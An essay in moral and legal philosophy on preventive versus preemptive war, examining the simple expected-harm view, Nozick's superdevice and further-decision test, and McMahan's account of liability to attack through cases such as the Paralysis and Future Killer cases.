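# Preventive war and preemptive self-defence: why the probability of attack does not settle whether a rising rival may be struck

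## Preemptive and preventive force: the distinction and the question

In a preventive war, one state attacks another that is not about to attack it, in order to remove a danger it expects later. A preemptive attack is also a first strike, but against an enemy that is about to attack. On the usual view, a state may sometimes strike preemptively but may not go to war merely because a rival is growing stronger and might attack one day. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anything justifies this difference and, if so, what. The answer matters for nuclear programmes, for terrorism and, more recently, for proposals to sabotage or bomb a rival's advanced AI projects.

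Suppose a state, X, has two hostile neighbours. The first has fuelled its missiles and ordered its crews to launch tomorrow morning, and X has intercepted the order. The second has not ordered an attack, but its economy and army are growing, it has a border dispute with X, and X's analysts think it might attack within the next ten years, once it is stronger than X. X would be using preemptive force if it bombed the first neighbour's missiles tonight, and preventive force if it bombed the second neighbour's arms factories.

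### Where the line runs

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, classifies defensive force by how far the attack has progressed. Force that repels an attack already under way is defence. Force that stops an imminent attack is preemptive defence. Force against a threat that is foreseen but not imminent is preventive defence, and a war begun for that purpose is a preventive war. An attack is imminent when it is about to happen, so that only force can stop it in time. The state that shoots first is not necessarily the aggressor. The philosopher Robert Nozick accepted this in *Hard Thoughts About Warfare*, his review in Reason of Michael Walzer's book on just and unjust wars, where he held that a threat of imminent aggressive war may be enough to justify the defending state in firing first.

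Writers often blur preemption and prevention. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick wrote that under the usual doctrine a country may sometimes launch "a preemptive attack, or a preventive war", as if the two were the same. His examples include an enemy about to attack and an enemy that has announced it will attack once its forces reach a certain level of readiness, a level it expects to reach soon. The second attack might still be months away, so force against it could well be preventive on McMahan's definitions. Nozick nevertheless counted it among the permitted cases, which suggests that he did not think permissibility depended on timing alone.

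Governments have had something to gain from blurring the distinction between preemption and prevention. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the administration of George W. Bush proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and rogue states, and promised to act preemptively even where the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain. But nobody is in a position to call an attack imminent without knowing when it will come. McMahan reads the document as claiming a right of preventive defence under the less contentious name of preemption. Vice President Cheney came close to admitting this in October 2003, when he mocked critics who had objected that the threat from Saddam Hussein was not imminent. He said that tyrants and terrorists do not politely announce their intentions before they strike, which treated imminence as beside the point and did not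 show that the threat had been imminent.

Lawyers also differ on where to draw the lines. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, distinguishes three classes where McMahan has two. "Anticipatory" self-defence responds to an imminent attack, as when the enemy is about to launch missiles. "Pre-emptive" self-defence halts a tangible course of action that the victim has good reason to think will soon become an attack. "Preventive" self-defence responds to a serious threat that is further off. Much pre-emptive self-defence in this scheme is therefore preventive in McMahan's sense, because the attack is near but not yet imminent.

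### What a threat is made of

The word "threat" can refer to several different facts. A rival has a *capability* if it could do the harm, and an *intention* if it means to. It has made a *decision* if its leaders have settled on the attack, rather than merely hoping to retake a lost province some day. The other facts are the attack's *timing* (how soon it would come), its *probability*, and the *size of the harm* it would do. In *Just Strike*, a thesis on preemption for military commanders, Major John Huntsman similarly divides a threat into resolve and capability, and treats near certainty, timing and proportionality as further conditions.

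In practice, these facts do not always occur together. An ally with nuclear weapons has the capability to destroy X's cities but no intention of doing so, while a small terrorist group may have the intention but lack the means. An attack can be certain but five years away, and one due tomorrow can be uncertain because it depends on the weather. Probability differs in kind from the other items on the list because it is an estimate that X's analysts make from what they know about capability, intention and the rest. Two rivals can therefore pose the same probability of attack for different reasons, as when one has decided to attack with a weapon that seldom works and the other has reliable weapons but no plan to use them.

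Three moral concepts govern what X may do about a threat, and they apply to individuals as well as states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates them with short cases.

To be *liable* to attack is to have lost, through one's own conduct, the right not to be attacked for a given purpose. A man who tries to murder his rival is liable to defensive force, so the rival does not wrong him by killing him to survive.

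*Necessity* requires that no less harmful means would avert the threat. If breaking the attacker's arm would save the victim as surely as killing him, the victim may not kill. Chances of success also matter, so the victim need not settle for breaking the arm if that has a one-in-ten chance of saving his life and killing has a nine-in-ten chance.

*Proportionality* is the requirement that force not do excessive harm compared with the harm it averts. If a woman can escape a slap only by burning her attacker to death, she must put up with the slap, even though the attacker is in the wrong.

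International lawyers use two of these words slightly differently. An article in JUSTICE (2026) quotes a definition of proportionate force as force that does not exceed, in manner or aim, the necessity that provoked it. Under that definition, lawyers compare the force used with what the defence requires, whereas the moral comparison is between two amounts of harm.

### The simple probability view

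None of these concepts mentions imminence, and it is natural to wonder whether anything is lost by dropping it. Attacks that have not happened yet may never happen, so anyone who weighs them has to discount them. The usual way to do this is to calculate the expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

If *p* is the probability of an attack and *H* the number of people it would kill, the expected harm is *pH* deaths. The simple probability view is that a state may use force once the expected harm is high enough, given the harm that force would do. Imminence then matters only as evidence. Fuelled missiles show that an attack is very likely, while a growing army is much weaker evidence of one, but if X had equally good evidence of an attack far in the future, the delay would make no moral difference.

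McMahan gives this as the "obvious" explanation of why an actual or imminent attack matters, then questions whether it is the whole explanation. It is appealing partly because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. Even a man who is being stabbed can only ward off the next wound, so in that sense, as McMahan observes, all defence is preventive. Larry Alexander (2011) similarly argues in *Self-Defense* that self-defence is always preemptive, because it comes before the act to which it responds. If every act of defence relies on a prediction, the difference between the fuelled missiles and the growing army begins to look like a difference in probability.

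Someone in the middle of an assault may turn out to be incompetent, repent, or be stopped by the pain of a kidney stone. McMahan uses such cases to show that the harm from an attack in progress is only probable, and that the harm from an attack some way off can be more probable.

In other cases, waiting until an attack is imminent means waiting too long. Some women whose husbands had beaten them severely have killed the men while they slept, reasonably believing that their husbands would soon put their lives in grave danger. McMahan reports that courts refused these women the justification of self-defence even when the courts accepted that the belief was reasonable. The law required the women to wait for an attack they might not have survived. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law article, argues more generally that if force is the only way to stop an unlawful attack, a rule that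 also demands imminence forbids the victim her only defence. It concludes that the law should drop the requirement, and hints at consequences for preventive war.

This argument shows that imminence is not needed in every case, but not that it is only a sign of something else. In *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, Onder Bakircioglu denies that the requirement is a mere proxy for necessity. He argues that it marks the point at which private persons may use force because no public institution can protect them. On this account, a citizen with a month's warning is supposed to go to the police. A defender of the simple view can reply that the women in these cases often could not get that protection, and that states have no police force to call. The reply has some weight, but it leaves open whether states should have to turn to some common authority before they act on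 a distant danger.

The simple view also fits the way people handle risk elsewhere. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that nearly every act imposes some risk on others, including driving, lighting a campfire and developing a nuclear weapon, and recommends weighing the magnitude and probability of the harm in borderline cases. It would be odd if this reasoning applied to campfires but not to hostile states. Alexander complains that almost none of the large philosophical literature on self-defence discusses how probable an attack must be before one may respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also mostly sets uncertainty aside, though it points to a growing body of work on the subject.

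### What the view would permit

Suppose, for example, that the first neighbour has a 90% chance of launching its missiles tomorrow, and that they would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is 9,000 deaths. The second neighbour has only a 5% chance of attacking in the next ten years, but by then its attack would kill a million people, so the expected harm is 50,000 deaths. On the simple view, the growing neighbour is more than five times as grave a threat, although it has not decided to attack anyone.

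A careful version of the view counts the costs of striking as well. Let *q* be the probability of attack that remains after the strike, *C* the expected harm that the strike itself does, and *k* the extra weight X must give to harm that it inflicts. X may then strike if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *k* × *C*

Suppose that bombing the factories would kill 2,000 people and end the danger completely. The left side is 50,000 and *C* is 2,000, so the strike passes for any *k* below 25, even one that gives great weight to the rights of the people bombed.

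In nineteen cases out of twenty, however, the second neighbour would never have attacked. If twenty states in X's position all struck, they would kill 40,000 people between them and could expect to prevent one attack, which would have killed a million. Someone who considers only the totals will think the strikes clearly worthwhile. Another person could accept the same figures and still object that 38,000 of those killed lived in states that were never going to attack, and died for what their governments might have done.

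With different estimates, the formula can just as easily rule out the strike. If the strike carried a 10% risk of setting off a war that killed a million people, *C* would rise to 102,000 and the strike would fail even at *k* = 1. Diplomacy or deterrence might also remove the danger with less harm, in which case the strike would fail the test of necessity. The simple view therefore does not license preventive war in general, but it makes the verdict depend entirely on the estimates, and no probability of attack is too low to justify a strike if the possible harm is large enough.

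Governments have reasoned in a similar way. The 2002 strategy argued that the greater the threat, the riskier it is to wait and the stronger a state's grounds for acting first, even if it does not know when or where the enemy will attack. According to a legal analysis on the website Just Security, the Bush administration's reading of self-defence covered possible future attacks even where their probability was "relatively low". *Retaliatory sovereignty* (Iruobe and Uhumuavbi, 2026) finds that claims of self-defence increasingly rely on predictive risk assessments and algorithms that identify threats. The Federalist Society's *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum* (2026) discussed whether international law should allow more anticipatory force against developing threats. Defenders of the traditional standard fear that a looser one would give aggressors a pretext.

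### Rational, lawful, permissible

Arguments about preventive war often confuse three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a strike is rational, meaning that it serves the aims of the state that makes it, as a conqueror's attack can. The second is whether the strike is lawful under the United Nations Charter and customary law. McMahan reports that lawyers disagree about preemption but broadly agree that preventive war is illegal. The third is whether the strike is morally permissible, which McMahan considers an open question. A woman who kills her sleeping husband because she has no other way to survive may do something that the law forbids but morality allows. McMahan warns that a preventive war can be rational and still unjust if the people it kills have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack.

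The formula for expected harm adds to the confusion because it appears in both the rational and the moral calculation. A state that asks only what is rational may count only its own losses, so the 2,000 deaths in the neighbour's factories matter to it only to the extent that they bring retaliation or disgrace. On the moral version of the simple view, X must also count those deaths, and give them at least as much weight as deaths among its own people. Nozick objected to this moral version, using the example of an imagined weapon already committed to use. He denied that even an honest count of everyone's expected losses could explain why X may strike one neighbour and not the other.

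## Nozick's thought experiment: equal probability, different verdict

The imagined weapon appears in Nozick's *Further Considerations on the Argument for the State* (1974), a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He was mainly trying to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and he turned to preventive war because his argument seemed to let the strong suppress anyone who might one day rival them.

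### Why a book about the state discusses war

American libertarians in the 1960s disagreed about whether any state could respect individual rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, recounts a challenge that Roy Childs put to the novelist Ayn Rand in 1969. If a citizen sets up a protection service that competes with the state, the state must either close it by force, thereby starting violence, which Rand's own principles condemned, or let it operate and lose the monopoly that makes it a state.

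Nozick starts from a society without a state, in which people buy protection from private agencies and one agency comes to dominate its area. Some outsiders still enforce their own rights and might punish the agency's clients after careless or unfair trials. Nozick held that the agency may forbid these trials because of the risk to its clients, provided it compensates the outsiders for the disadvantage. An agency that does this has a monopoly in practice.

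But a growing competitor is also a risk to the dominant agency's clients. The competitor might overtake the dominant agency, or several small agencies might unite against it. If risk is enough to justify a prohibition, the dominant agency could apparently forbid its clients to switch and keep everyone else weak. The same reasoning would let a man who feared what an agency might later do to him forbid his neighbours to form one, and then no state could arise by rightful means.

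Nozick used a small game to show that self-interest would not prevent this. Each of two people can join an agency and either let the other join one or try to stop him. If both let the other join, each gets 5 points. If only one tries to stop the other, he gets 6 and the other gets 4. If both try, each gets 5. Trying to stop the other scores one point more against anyone who joins an agency, and in Nozick's full table it scores no worse against someone who stays out. Each person is also surer of his own peaceful intentions than of the other's, a problem for which Nozick cites Thomas Schelling's essay on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Nozick needed a moral reason why an agency may forbid dangerous trials but not a competitor's growth, and he looked for it in a pair of cases that people already distinguished.

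### The superdevice and the roulette wheel

Under what Nozick calls the usual doctrine, country X may strike country Y if Y's attack is imminent or announced, but not if Y is merely getting stronger and, given how nations behave, might well attack once it is stronger still. The doctrine is less uniform than he suggests. Dipert (2021) points out that the major just war theorists wrote little that clearly addresses preventive war, and that Hugo Grotius allowed it in 1625 in rare cases of "moral certainty" that the enemy would attack. Nozick's contrast still holds despite this exception, because the fact that a state might well attack falls far short of moral certainty that it will.

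Nozick tested the natural explanation of the contrast, that an attack is much more probable in the permitted cases, by holding the probability fixed and changing everything else. In his example, experts from neutral countries estimate how likely the growing country Y is to attack X within the next ten years. Nozick offers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 as possible estimates, and his argument does not depend on which is right.

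Nozick then imagines that Y's laboratories have produced a superdevice that has exactly that probability of conquering X and will otherwise do nothing. The device might be unreliable, or it might work by chance. Y has committed itself to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick holds that X may attack in self-defence, or threaten to attack unless Y dismantles the device within two days.

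Nozick then lowers the probability further. If Y were spinning a roulette wheel with a 0.025 chance of inflicting the damage of a war on X (slightly less than the chance of the ball landing on a given number), X could still defend itself. Yet X may not attack Y for arming, even when the chance of war is just as high.

If only the probability and size of the harm mattered, cases alike in both would get the same verdict. The superdevice and the arms build-up are alike in both but get different verdicts, so something else must matter. The roulette wheel also rules out any single probability cut-off. If a 2.5% chance of war is enough to allow force against the wheel, a 50% chance should be enough to allow force against the arms build-up. If 50% is too low, so is 2.5%, and X would have to let Y spin the wheel.

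The growing neighbour in the earlier example had a 5% chance of starting a war that would kill a million people, which is an expected harm of 50,000 deaths. A device with the same chance of killing as many people has the same expected harm. Suppose that a strike on either the neighbour's arms factories or the device would kill 10,000 people and remove the danger completely. Both strikes then pass the simple view's test for any *k* below 5. Anyone who thinks that X may strike the device but not the factories needs a reason that is not in the formula.

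Nozick does not argue for either verdict. He takes the verdict about arming from the usual doctrine and expects his reader to share the verdict about the device. A defender of the simple view could therefore permit a strike in both cases, or in neither. Warren notes that philosophers have written mostly about the second part of Nozick's book, on states that do more than protect rights, and some of the most useful tests of this passage come from work on self-defence.

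In *The Solid Core in Some Suspect Approaches to Targeted Killings*, Katz (2022) imagines a wife who foresees that her husband is about to discover her infidelity. She has excellent reason to think that he will then kill her, although he has not yet formed the intention. If she may kill him first, he may surely defend himself against her, so both would be acting in self-defence even though neither is mistaken about the facts. Katz finds this hard to accept and concludes that if one of them lacks the right, it is the wife. He infers that imminence is "no mere stand-in for probability".

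The same difficulty arises between states. If X sends bombers against Y's arms factories when Y has decided nothing, Y seems entitled to shoot them down. It is much harder to believe that Y may shoot down bombers sent to stop the countdown. This difference gives Nozick's verdicts some support beyond intuition alone, although a defender of the simple view might reply that in war both sides are sometimes justified in fighting.

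### Where probability still counts

Nozick still thought probability mattered. He wrote that the issue is not "merely" how high the probability is, and he required a dangerous act to carry a "high enough" probability of a border crossing, his term for a violation of someone's rights. He gave no figure, but the roulette example implies that 2.5% is enough when the harm is that of a war. If the superdevice had one chance in a billion of working and would kill a million people, the expected harm would be a thousandth of a death, and X would not be justified in killing 10,000 people to prevent it.

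Nozick does not draw the line at imminence either, since he permits force against the announced attack. Katz, by contrast, defends imminence by comparing it with the law of criminal attempts. The law does not punish someone for an attempt until he has gone beyond mere preparation, however sure we are that he will carry out the crime he has planned. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), New York police stopped a group of would-be robbers before they had found the man they intended to rob. The court acquitted them of attempted robbery and praised the police. Katz concedes that the police were right to step in, so the case shows that it can be right to prevent a crime before it is right to punish anyone for attempting it. Nozick could say that the men had already decided on the robbery, which is what matters on his account.

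Nozick's review of Walzer in Reason bears on how much harm X may do, although he did not return to the superdevice there. He proposed that an act whose moral benefit outweighs its moral harm is still wrong if a less harmful alternative exists and the act's extra benefit does not make up for its extra harm. Suppose that X could sabotage the superdevice, killing 500 people and reducing the danger from 5% to 0.5%. This would avert 45,000 expected deaths, while the full strike would avert 50,000 but kill 10,000 people. The full strike saves 5,000 more but kills 9,500 more, so under this principle X may not choose it, even though it averts five times as many expected deaths as it causes.

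This rule makes the simple view more demanding, but it cannot explain Nozick's contrast, because sabotaging the arms factories under the same conditions would satisfy the rule just as easily as sabotaging the device.

### The further-decision test

Nozick explains the different verdicts by whether Y must make a further decision before X is harmed. Once Y has started the countdown, X can be harmed without Y doing anything more. The arms build-up makes Y better able to attack, and so more likely to decide to, but X is not harmed unless Y makes that decision. On his view, others may forbid a dangerous act that can cause harm with nothing more from the agent, but not a process that leads to harm only through a further decision.

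Nozick tentatively proposes that an act is not wrong, and others may not prohibit it, if it is harmless without a further major decision to commit wrong. The exception is a planned prelude, an act done as a step in a wrong the agent already intends.

To apply the principle, Nozick imagines that the agent has become permanently unwilling to make the further wrong decision, and considers whether the act would still be wrong. If Y's leaders could never bring themselves to attack, their new tanks would harm nobody. But a superdevice that Y had already released and could no longer stop would still threaten X, even if Y's leaders changed their minds.

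Y may also have a good reason to arm, such as fear of X. Nozick limits his claim to acts that someone could have legitimate reasons to do and that lead to wrong only if the same person makes a further decision to do wrong. He leaves open whether others may prohibit an act that could only be meant to help someone else do wrong. He gives publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems as an example of an act that merely makes wrongdoing easier.

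The superdevice passes this test even though Y has only committed itself to using the weapon and somebody may still have to press a button next week. Nozick explains in a footnote that a process falls in the same category as the superdevice if it needs no significant new decision to cause harm, even if Y must reaffirm an old one. Pressing the button on schedule would be a reaffirmation, while an order to attack from a government that had never settled on war would be a new decision.

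In practice it can be hard to tell whether Y has already decided to attack or still has to make that choice. For example, Y's cabinet might have approved an invasion last year but review the plan every month and often come close to cancelling it. Each review is partly a reaffirmation and partly a fresh choice. One possible test is whether the invasion would go ahead if nobody in the government changed his mind. If it would, Y has already decided. Nozick did not offer this or any other criterion, and the words "major" and "significant" leave much room for argument.

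Decisions by other people do not protect Y in the same way. A commander who has ordered an attack cannot plead that his soldiers still have to choose whether to obey. Nozick says the principle concerns whether the person has already made the "thrust toward wrong" and it has left his hands. He also rejects the idea that each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming the soldiers would leave less for the commander. Two people who commit a murder together may each receive the full sentence of someone who acted alone.

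### The announced attack and the versions of the principle

Nozick mentions three versions of the principle, which differ in how much others may prohibit. Under the broadest, which we can call the wrong-decision version, they may prohibit wrong decisions, the acts that carry them out, and acts that are dangerous without any further wrong decision. Under the last-decision version, they may prohibit only the last wrong decision necessary to produce the harm. Under the point-of-no-return version, they may stop the agent only from passing the last clear point at which he could still reverse that decision.

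All three rule out attacking a state that is merely growing stronger, so Nozick did not need to choose among them. They differ on an announced attack. Suppose Y announces in January that it will invade X once it has forty divisions. It has thirty and expects to have the rest by June, when the cabinet will give the final order. The generals can recall the troops until midnight before the invasion.

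| Version | Y arms without any plan to attack | Y announces the invasion in January | Y has started the superdevice's countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-decision | X may not use force | X may use force from January | X may use force now |
| Last-decision | X may not use force | From January if the June order only reaffirms the plan; from June if it is a new decision | X may use force now, unless firing needs a new decision |
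| Point-of-no-return | X may not use force | X must wait until midnight is close | X must wait until the last chance to stop the countdown is close |

Raising ten more divisions would be harmless if Y were certain never to invade. X may act in January only because Y is raising them as a planned prelude to the invasion. Without the principle's exception for planned preludes, X would have to wait until Y gave the order to invade.

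The point-of-no-return version fits poorly with Nozick's original cases. Under the usual doctrine, as he describes it, X may strike before Y reaches its announced level of readiness, not just on the eve of the invasion. He also says that X may attack the superdevice during the week of the countdown, or give Y two days to dismantle it. An ultimatum makes sense only if Y can still turn back, so Y has not yet reached the point of no return. The wrong-decision version fits both verdicts, and the last-decision version does too if reaffirmations do not count as new decisions.

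Conditional threats are a problem even for the wrong-decision version. The husband in Katz's example may have told his wife long ago that he would kill her if she was ever unfaithful, and Y has said that it will invade if it reaches forty divisions. Katz thinks that the husband has not formed an intention, whereas Nozick treats Y's announcement as grounds for force. One difference is that Y is working to reach forty divisions, while the husband is not trying to catch his wife. People also make such threats in anger without having decided anything, though governments do too.

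### Other differences between the two cases

The comparison is unfair because the device and the build-up, as Nozick describes them, differ in another way that would explain the verdicts.

If the superdevice goes off, it will do so within a week, while Y might attack at any time in ten years. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over the decade, the chance of an attack in any one week is about 1 in 10,000. The chance that the device goes off in the coming week is 1 in 20. X therefore has a reason to wait when facing the build-up that it does not have when facing the device.

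Suppose that X would recognise preparations for an attack in time to stop it, and that stopping it would result in 10,000 deaths. Striking now would certainly result in the same number. If X waited, those deaths would occur only if Y decided to attack, which has a 5% probability, so the expected number of deaths would be 500. A defender of the simple view could then agree with Nozick that X should strike the device and leave the build-up alone, without mentioning further decisions.

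X also has more ways to influence a growing rival. Over ten years it can negotiate, find allies and deter an attack, whereas a week leaves time for little except an ultimatum. The two estimates also differ in quality. Engineers might learn a device's failure rate from trials, but estimating the chance that Y attacks means forecasting what future leaders will choose. McMahan suggests checking how many predictions about the behaviour of states in last month's newspapers came true. Nozick's neutral experts would remove X's bias from the estimate, but he gives no reason to think they are good at forecasting.

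We have to remove these differences to find out whether the further decision matters in itself. Suppose Y has built a superdevice inside a mountain and will seal the shaft tonight, after which neither country can reach it. In ten years, the device has a 5% chance of killing a million people in X, and will otherwise do nothing. Now suppose instead that Y has no device and no plan to attack, but tonight will complete a defence system that makes its arms factories invulnerable. Forecasters with an excellent record estimate a 5% chance that Y will decide to attack in ten years' time, and the attack would also kill a million people. No treaty, threat or defensive preparation would change either figure. In both cases, X can end the danger only by striking tonight, and 10,000 people would die as a result.

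The two cases now match in when X has its last chance to act, the delay, the alternatives and the quality of the estimates. Nineteen times out of twenty, striking either the device or the factories would prove to have been unnecessary, so the objection that X would usually be killing people for nothing applies equally to both. The remaining difference is that the Y with the device has already chosen to risk the lives of people in X, while the other Y has not decided to harm anyone.

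Many people would probably still find striking the device easier to justify. They might also feel less sure than they did about Nozick's original pair of cases, and if so, part of that contrast came from X's freedom to wait. At 50%, the expected harm would rise to 500,000 deaths, and some people would then allow X to strike the factories too. They would struggle to call this self-defence against a wrong that Y had done, because it looks more like sacrificing some people to save many more.

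Two cases in the literature on self-defence form a similar pair. In McMahan's "Paralysis Case", an illness will leave you helpless in about a week, and an old enemy tells you he will kill you then. You find the plans in his diary, but the police do not believe you and you have no other hospital to go to. McMahan thinks you may kill him now. Katz imagines a would-be terrorist who has talked of an attack but has not firmly resolved on it. We can predict with great confidence that he will decide to strike, and by then it will be too late to stop him. Katz reports the general intuition that we may not kill him yet.

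In both cases a future attack is probable and the last chance to prevent it is now. Under Nozick's test, the relevant difference is that the man with the diary has decided to attack and the would-be terrorist has not. The cases are not perfectly matched, since the man with the diary has also written a detailed plan and announced it to his victim.

Real estimates often combine the two kinds of danger. Suppose there is a 4% chance that Y has a secret plan to attack, and that it would carry out such a plan three times in four. This adds 3 percentage points to the probability of war. If there is also a 2% chance that a Y without a plan will adopt one later, the total is close to 5%. On Nozick's test, only the 3 points from existing plans can support force, and even then there is a 96% chance that X would be attacking a state with no plan to attack. Nozick does not discuss how sure X must be that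 Y has already decided to attack. A defender of his test must answer that question too, and the answer will involve probability.

### Waiting until it is too late

Nozick anticipated the complaint that his principle requires X to wait until it can no longer defend itself. If Y's build-up succeeds, X may be far weaker, or even helpless, by the time Y decides to attack and X gains the right to use force. Nozick replied that if the early stages of the build-up involve no commitment to a later wrong, and Y has good non-aggressive reasons for them, it is "not absurd" to hold that X may not interfere, even though X will be weaker later.

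Nozick's reply is easiest to accept when waiting only makes defence deadlier. If stopping an attack later would mean 30,000 deaths instead of 10,000, the expected toll of waiting is 5% of 30,000, or 1,500 deaths, still far fewer than the 10,000 from striking now. X should also wait on the simple view, so following Nozick's principle involves no sacrifice. If waiting makes defence impossible, however, X has to accept 50,000 expected deaths when it could have limited the loss to 10,000. Nozick's phrase "less strong position" understates that outcome. Calling the restriction "not absurd" defends it against the charge of incoherence but does not show that X ought to accept it.

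X may, however, build up its own forces or find new allies. The principle that protects Y's build-up also protects these measures, so Y may not attack X for taking them. Under Nozick's conditions, the reply does not cover a Y that has already committed itself to war or has no honest reason for its weapons.

In an endnote Nozick considers how X might try to evade the restriction. Since an agency that forbids risky acts must compensate the people it restricts, X might forbid Y to arm, annex it, and claim that protecting Y's citizens compensates them. He leaves the reader to explain why this would not excuse the aggression. One answer is that compensation is due when a prohibition is already permissible, and on his principle X had no right to forbid the build-up. He applies the same principle to preventive detention, which he thinks is wrong where the feared crime depends on a decision the person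 has not yet made.

Nozick did not explain why a further decision should matter so much, and said that his purposes in the book did not require the underlying theory. One possible reason is that a person who has not yet decided to do wrong may still decide against it, and others should leave him that chance. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan considers this reason when someone already intends a murder. He doubts that an innocent person must bear a much greater risk of being killed so that the would-be murderer can change his mind. His doubt does not conflict with Nozick's test, because the would-be murderer has already made his decision.

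McMahan then applies the argument to someone who is still seriously considering a murder. Suppose his deliberation raises the victim's risk of being murdered from almost zero to 10%, and he can only be stopped now. McMahan asks why the victim should bear that risk when the other man has wrongfully created it. If he is right, a person can become open to attack before he makes the further decision to kill, and leaders who were weighing a war of aggression could not claim Nozick's protection just because they had not yet decided on it. But McMahan's argument also depends on something the would-be murderer has done, even if only in thought. It gives X no complaint against Y if Y's leaders are building up their forces but have never considered attacking.

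## What a rival must have done to be liable to attack

Nozick did not explain why a person's decision to do wrong should change what others may do to him. McMahan argues, mostly from cases about individuals, that the decision matters because it can make the person liable to attack. In his view, someone who is not liable keeps his right not to be attacked, however dangerous he is.

McMahan reaches this view by arguing against his initial reasoning. He starts from the idea that all defence is preventive and that imminence matters only as evidence, so preventive war would have to meet only the requirements of necessity and proportionality. He then objects that this reasoning leaves out what the people on the other side have done.

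### The child who will probably kill

In McMahan's "Future Killer Case", scientists discover a rare combination of genes whose carriers have more than a 99% chance of becoming serial killers, even after the best available treatment. A five-year-old boy has the combination. He torments animals, bullies his playmates and collects bones, but he has committed no crime. McMahan asks whether we may lock him up for the rest of his life.

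Many people would reluctantly say yes, if nothing milder would protect the public. But they would hesitate to call it punishment, and McMahan thinks this hesitation is revealing. Even someone who believed that the only purpose of punishment was to protect society could insist that the state may punish only people who have committed an offence. Yaffe (2011) observes that punishing someone in advance seems no better than punishing him for something he did not do. "Quarantine" is a better word for what we would do to the boy. Officials who quarantine the carrier of a deadly disease claim that the danger to others outweighs his right to move about, not that he has lost that right.

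McMahan concludes that the boy is not liable, although he is almost certain to kill. McMahan infers that locking the boy up would wrong him, but not that we must let him go free. But in Nozick's roulette example, a 2.5% chance of harm is enough to justify force against the country spinning the wheel, so no probability threshold can explain both judgements.

The requirement of a prior wrong is much older than either philosopher. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in 1539 that a prince has no more authority over foreigners than over his own subjects. Since he may not use force against subjects who have done no wrong, he may not use it against innocent foreigners. Vitoria concluded that the only just cause for war is a harm already inflicted. McMahan notes that this forbids even preemptive war, because a state whose enemy has fuelled its missiles but not launched them has not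 yet suffered harm.

Later just war theorists relaxed the requirement. On the traditional theory, as McMahan describes it, people are liable to attack in war when they actively pose a threat, so soldiers are legitimate targets and civilians are not. McMahan rejects this too. He thinks that people become liable when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that they can become responsible well before they attack anyone.

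### Liability before an attack

McMahan's least controversial ground for preventive force is a present offence that raises the risk of a later attack. His example is a wife whose husband has credibly threatened to track her down and kill her if she leaves. The law professor Kimberly Ferzan, in *Defending Imminence*, argues that such a woman is a hostage, and that a hostage may kill to escape whether or not her captor intends to kill her. Ferzan applies the same reasoning to the legal scholar Paul Robinson's case of a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week and then brings him food each morning. The prisoner may kill him on the first morning, but Ferzan thinks the kidnapping alone justifies this.

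McMahan thinks Ferzan is right about long captivity but changes the case to show that captivity does not always justify killing. In his version, the husband will leave in two days for a year of military service overseas. He is drunk, has a history of violent jealousy, imagines that his wife will be unfaithful while he is away, and has threatened to beat her if she tries to leave the house. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, and he is not about to attack. McMahan nevertheless believes that she may kill him while he sleeps if she reasonably thinks her life is at serious risk. The husband has made himself liable to defensive force by holding her captive, and the captivity and the danger to her life together make killing him proportionate.

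Cheating on his taxes between rages would not make the husband liable to preventive force. McMahan requires the offence to be of a kind that can justify defence and to make the offender responsible for an increased risk of attack. In the clearest cases, the offence is both evidence of the later attack and a partial cause of it. Keeping the wife captive meets McMahan's condition because it leaves her within her husband's reach.

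A state may commit an offence that would not justify war by itself, as Egypt arguably did when it closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships in 1967. Suppose Y illegally blockades one of X's ports, and this alone would justify force that killed 50 people. The blockade also raises the chance of an invasion from 1% to 3%, and an invasion would kill 100,000. On McMahan's view, X could add the extra 2,000 expected deaths to its case for force. He gives no formula, and it is unclear whether X may also count the 1% risk that existed before the blockade.

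Nozick can agree that others may stop the husband or the blockade. His further-decision test protects only acts that would be harmless if the agent made no further wrong decisions, and holding someone captive is already harmful. But the husband may not yet have decided to kill his wife, so the danger to her life still depends on a further decision. McMahan allows her to count that danger when deciding how much force is proportionate. Nozick's principle is about which acts others may prohibit, and he does not say how it bears on proportionality. If he applied the test to each risk separately, the wife could use only as much force as two days of captivity would justify.

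McMahan and Nozick are closer on planning. In the original Paralysis Case, your enemy has worked out in his diary how he will kill you in hospital. McMahan compares him to a conspirator, whom the law can convict before he carries out the crime. The diary is good evidence of what the man will do, but McMahan gives equal weight to the planning as the first in a series of acts intended to end in your death. Nozick would call it a planned prelude. Your enemy could still change his mind, but he has already made the major decision, unlike the boy, who may be more likely to kill someone but has not planned anything.

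In McMahan's second version of the Paralysis Case, your enemy has made no preparations and has only formed the intention to kill you once you are helpless. He tells you this because he wants you to know that he has beaten you, and you are certain that he is not bluffing. McMahan believes that you may kill your enemy now if you have no other reliable way to survive. In his view, the announcement matters only because it is how you learn of the enemy's intention.

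McMahan argues that your enemy has greatly increased the probability of your murder by forming the intention to kill you, and that he is morally responsible for having done so. Now either you kill him or you remain exposed to a high risk that he will kill you. Since he created this choice, it is fair that he should be the one harmed. McMahan admits that this conclusion is unorthodox. Criminal law does not convict people for bare intentions, and traditional just war theory requires an attack or an imminent threat of one. Catholic moralists have long held that an intention can be wrong in itself, but McMahan knows of none who thought that it could make a person liable to defensive force.

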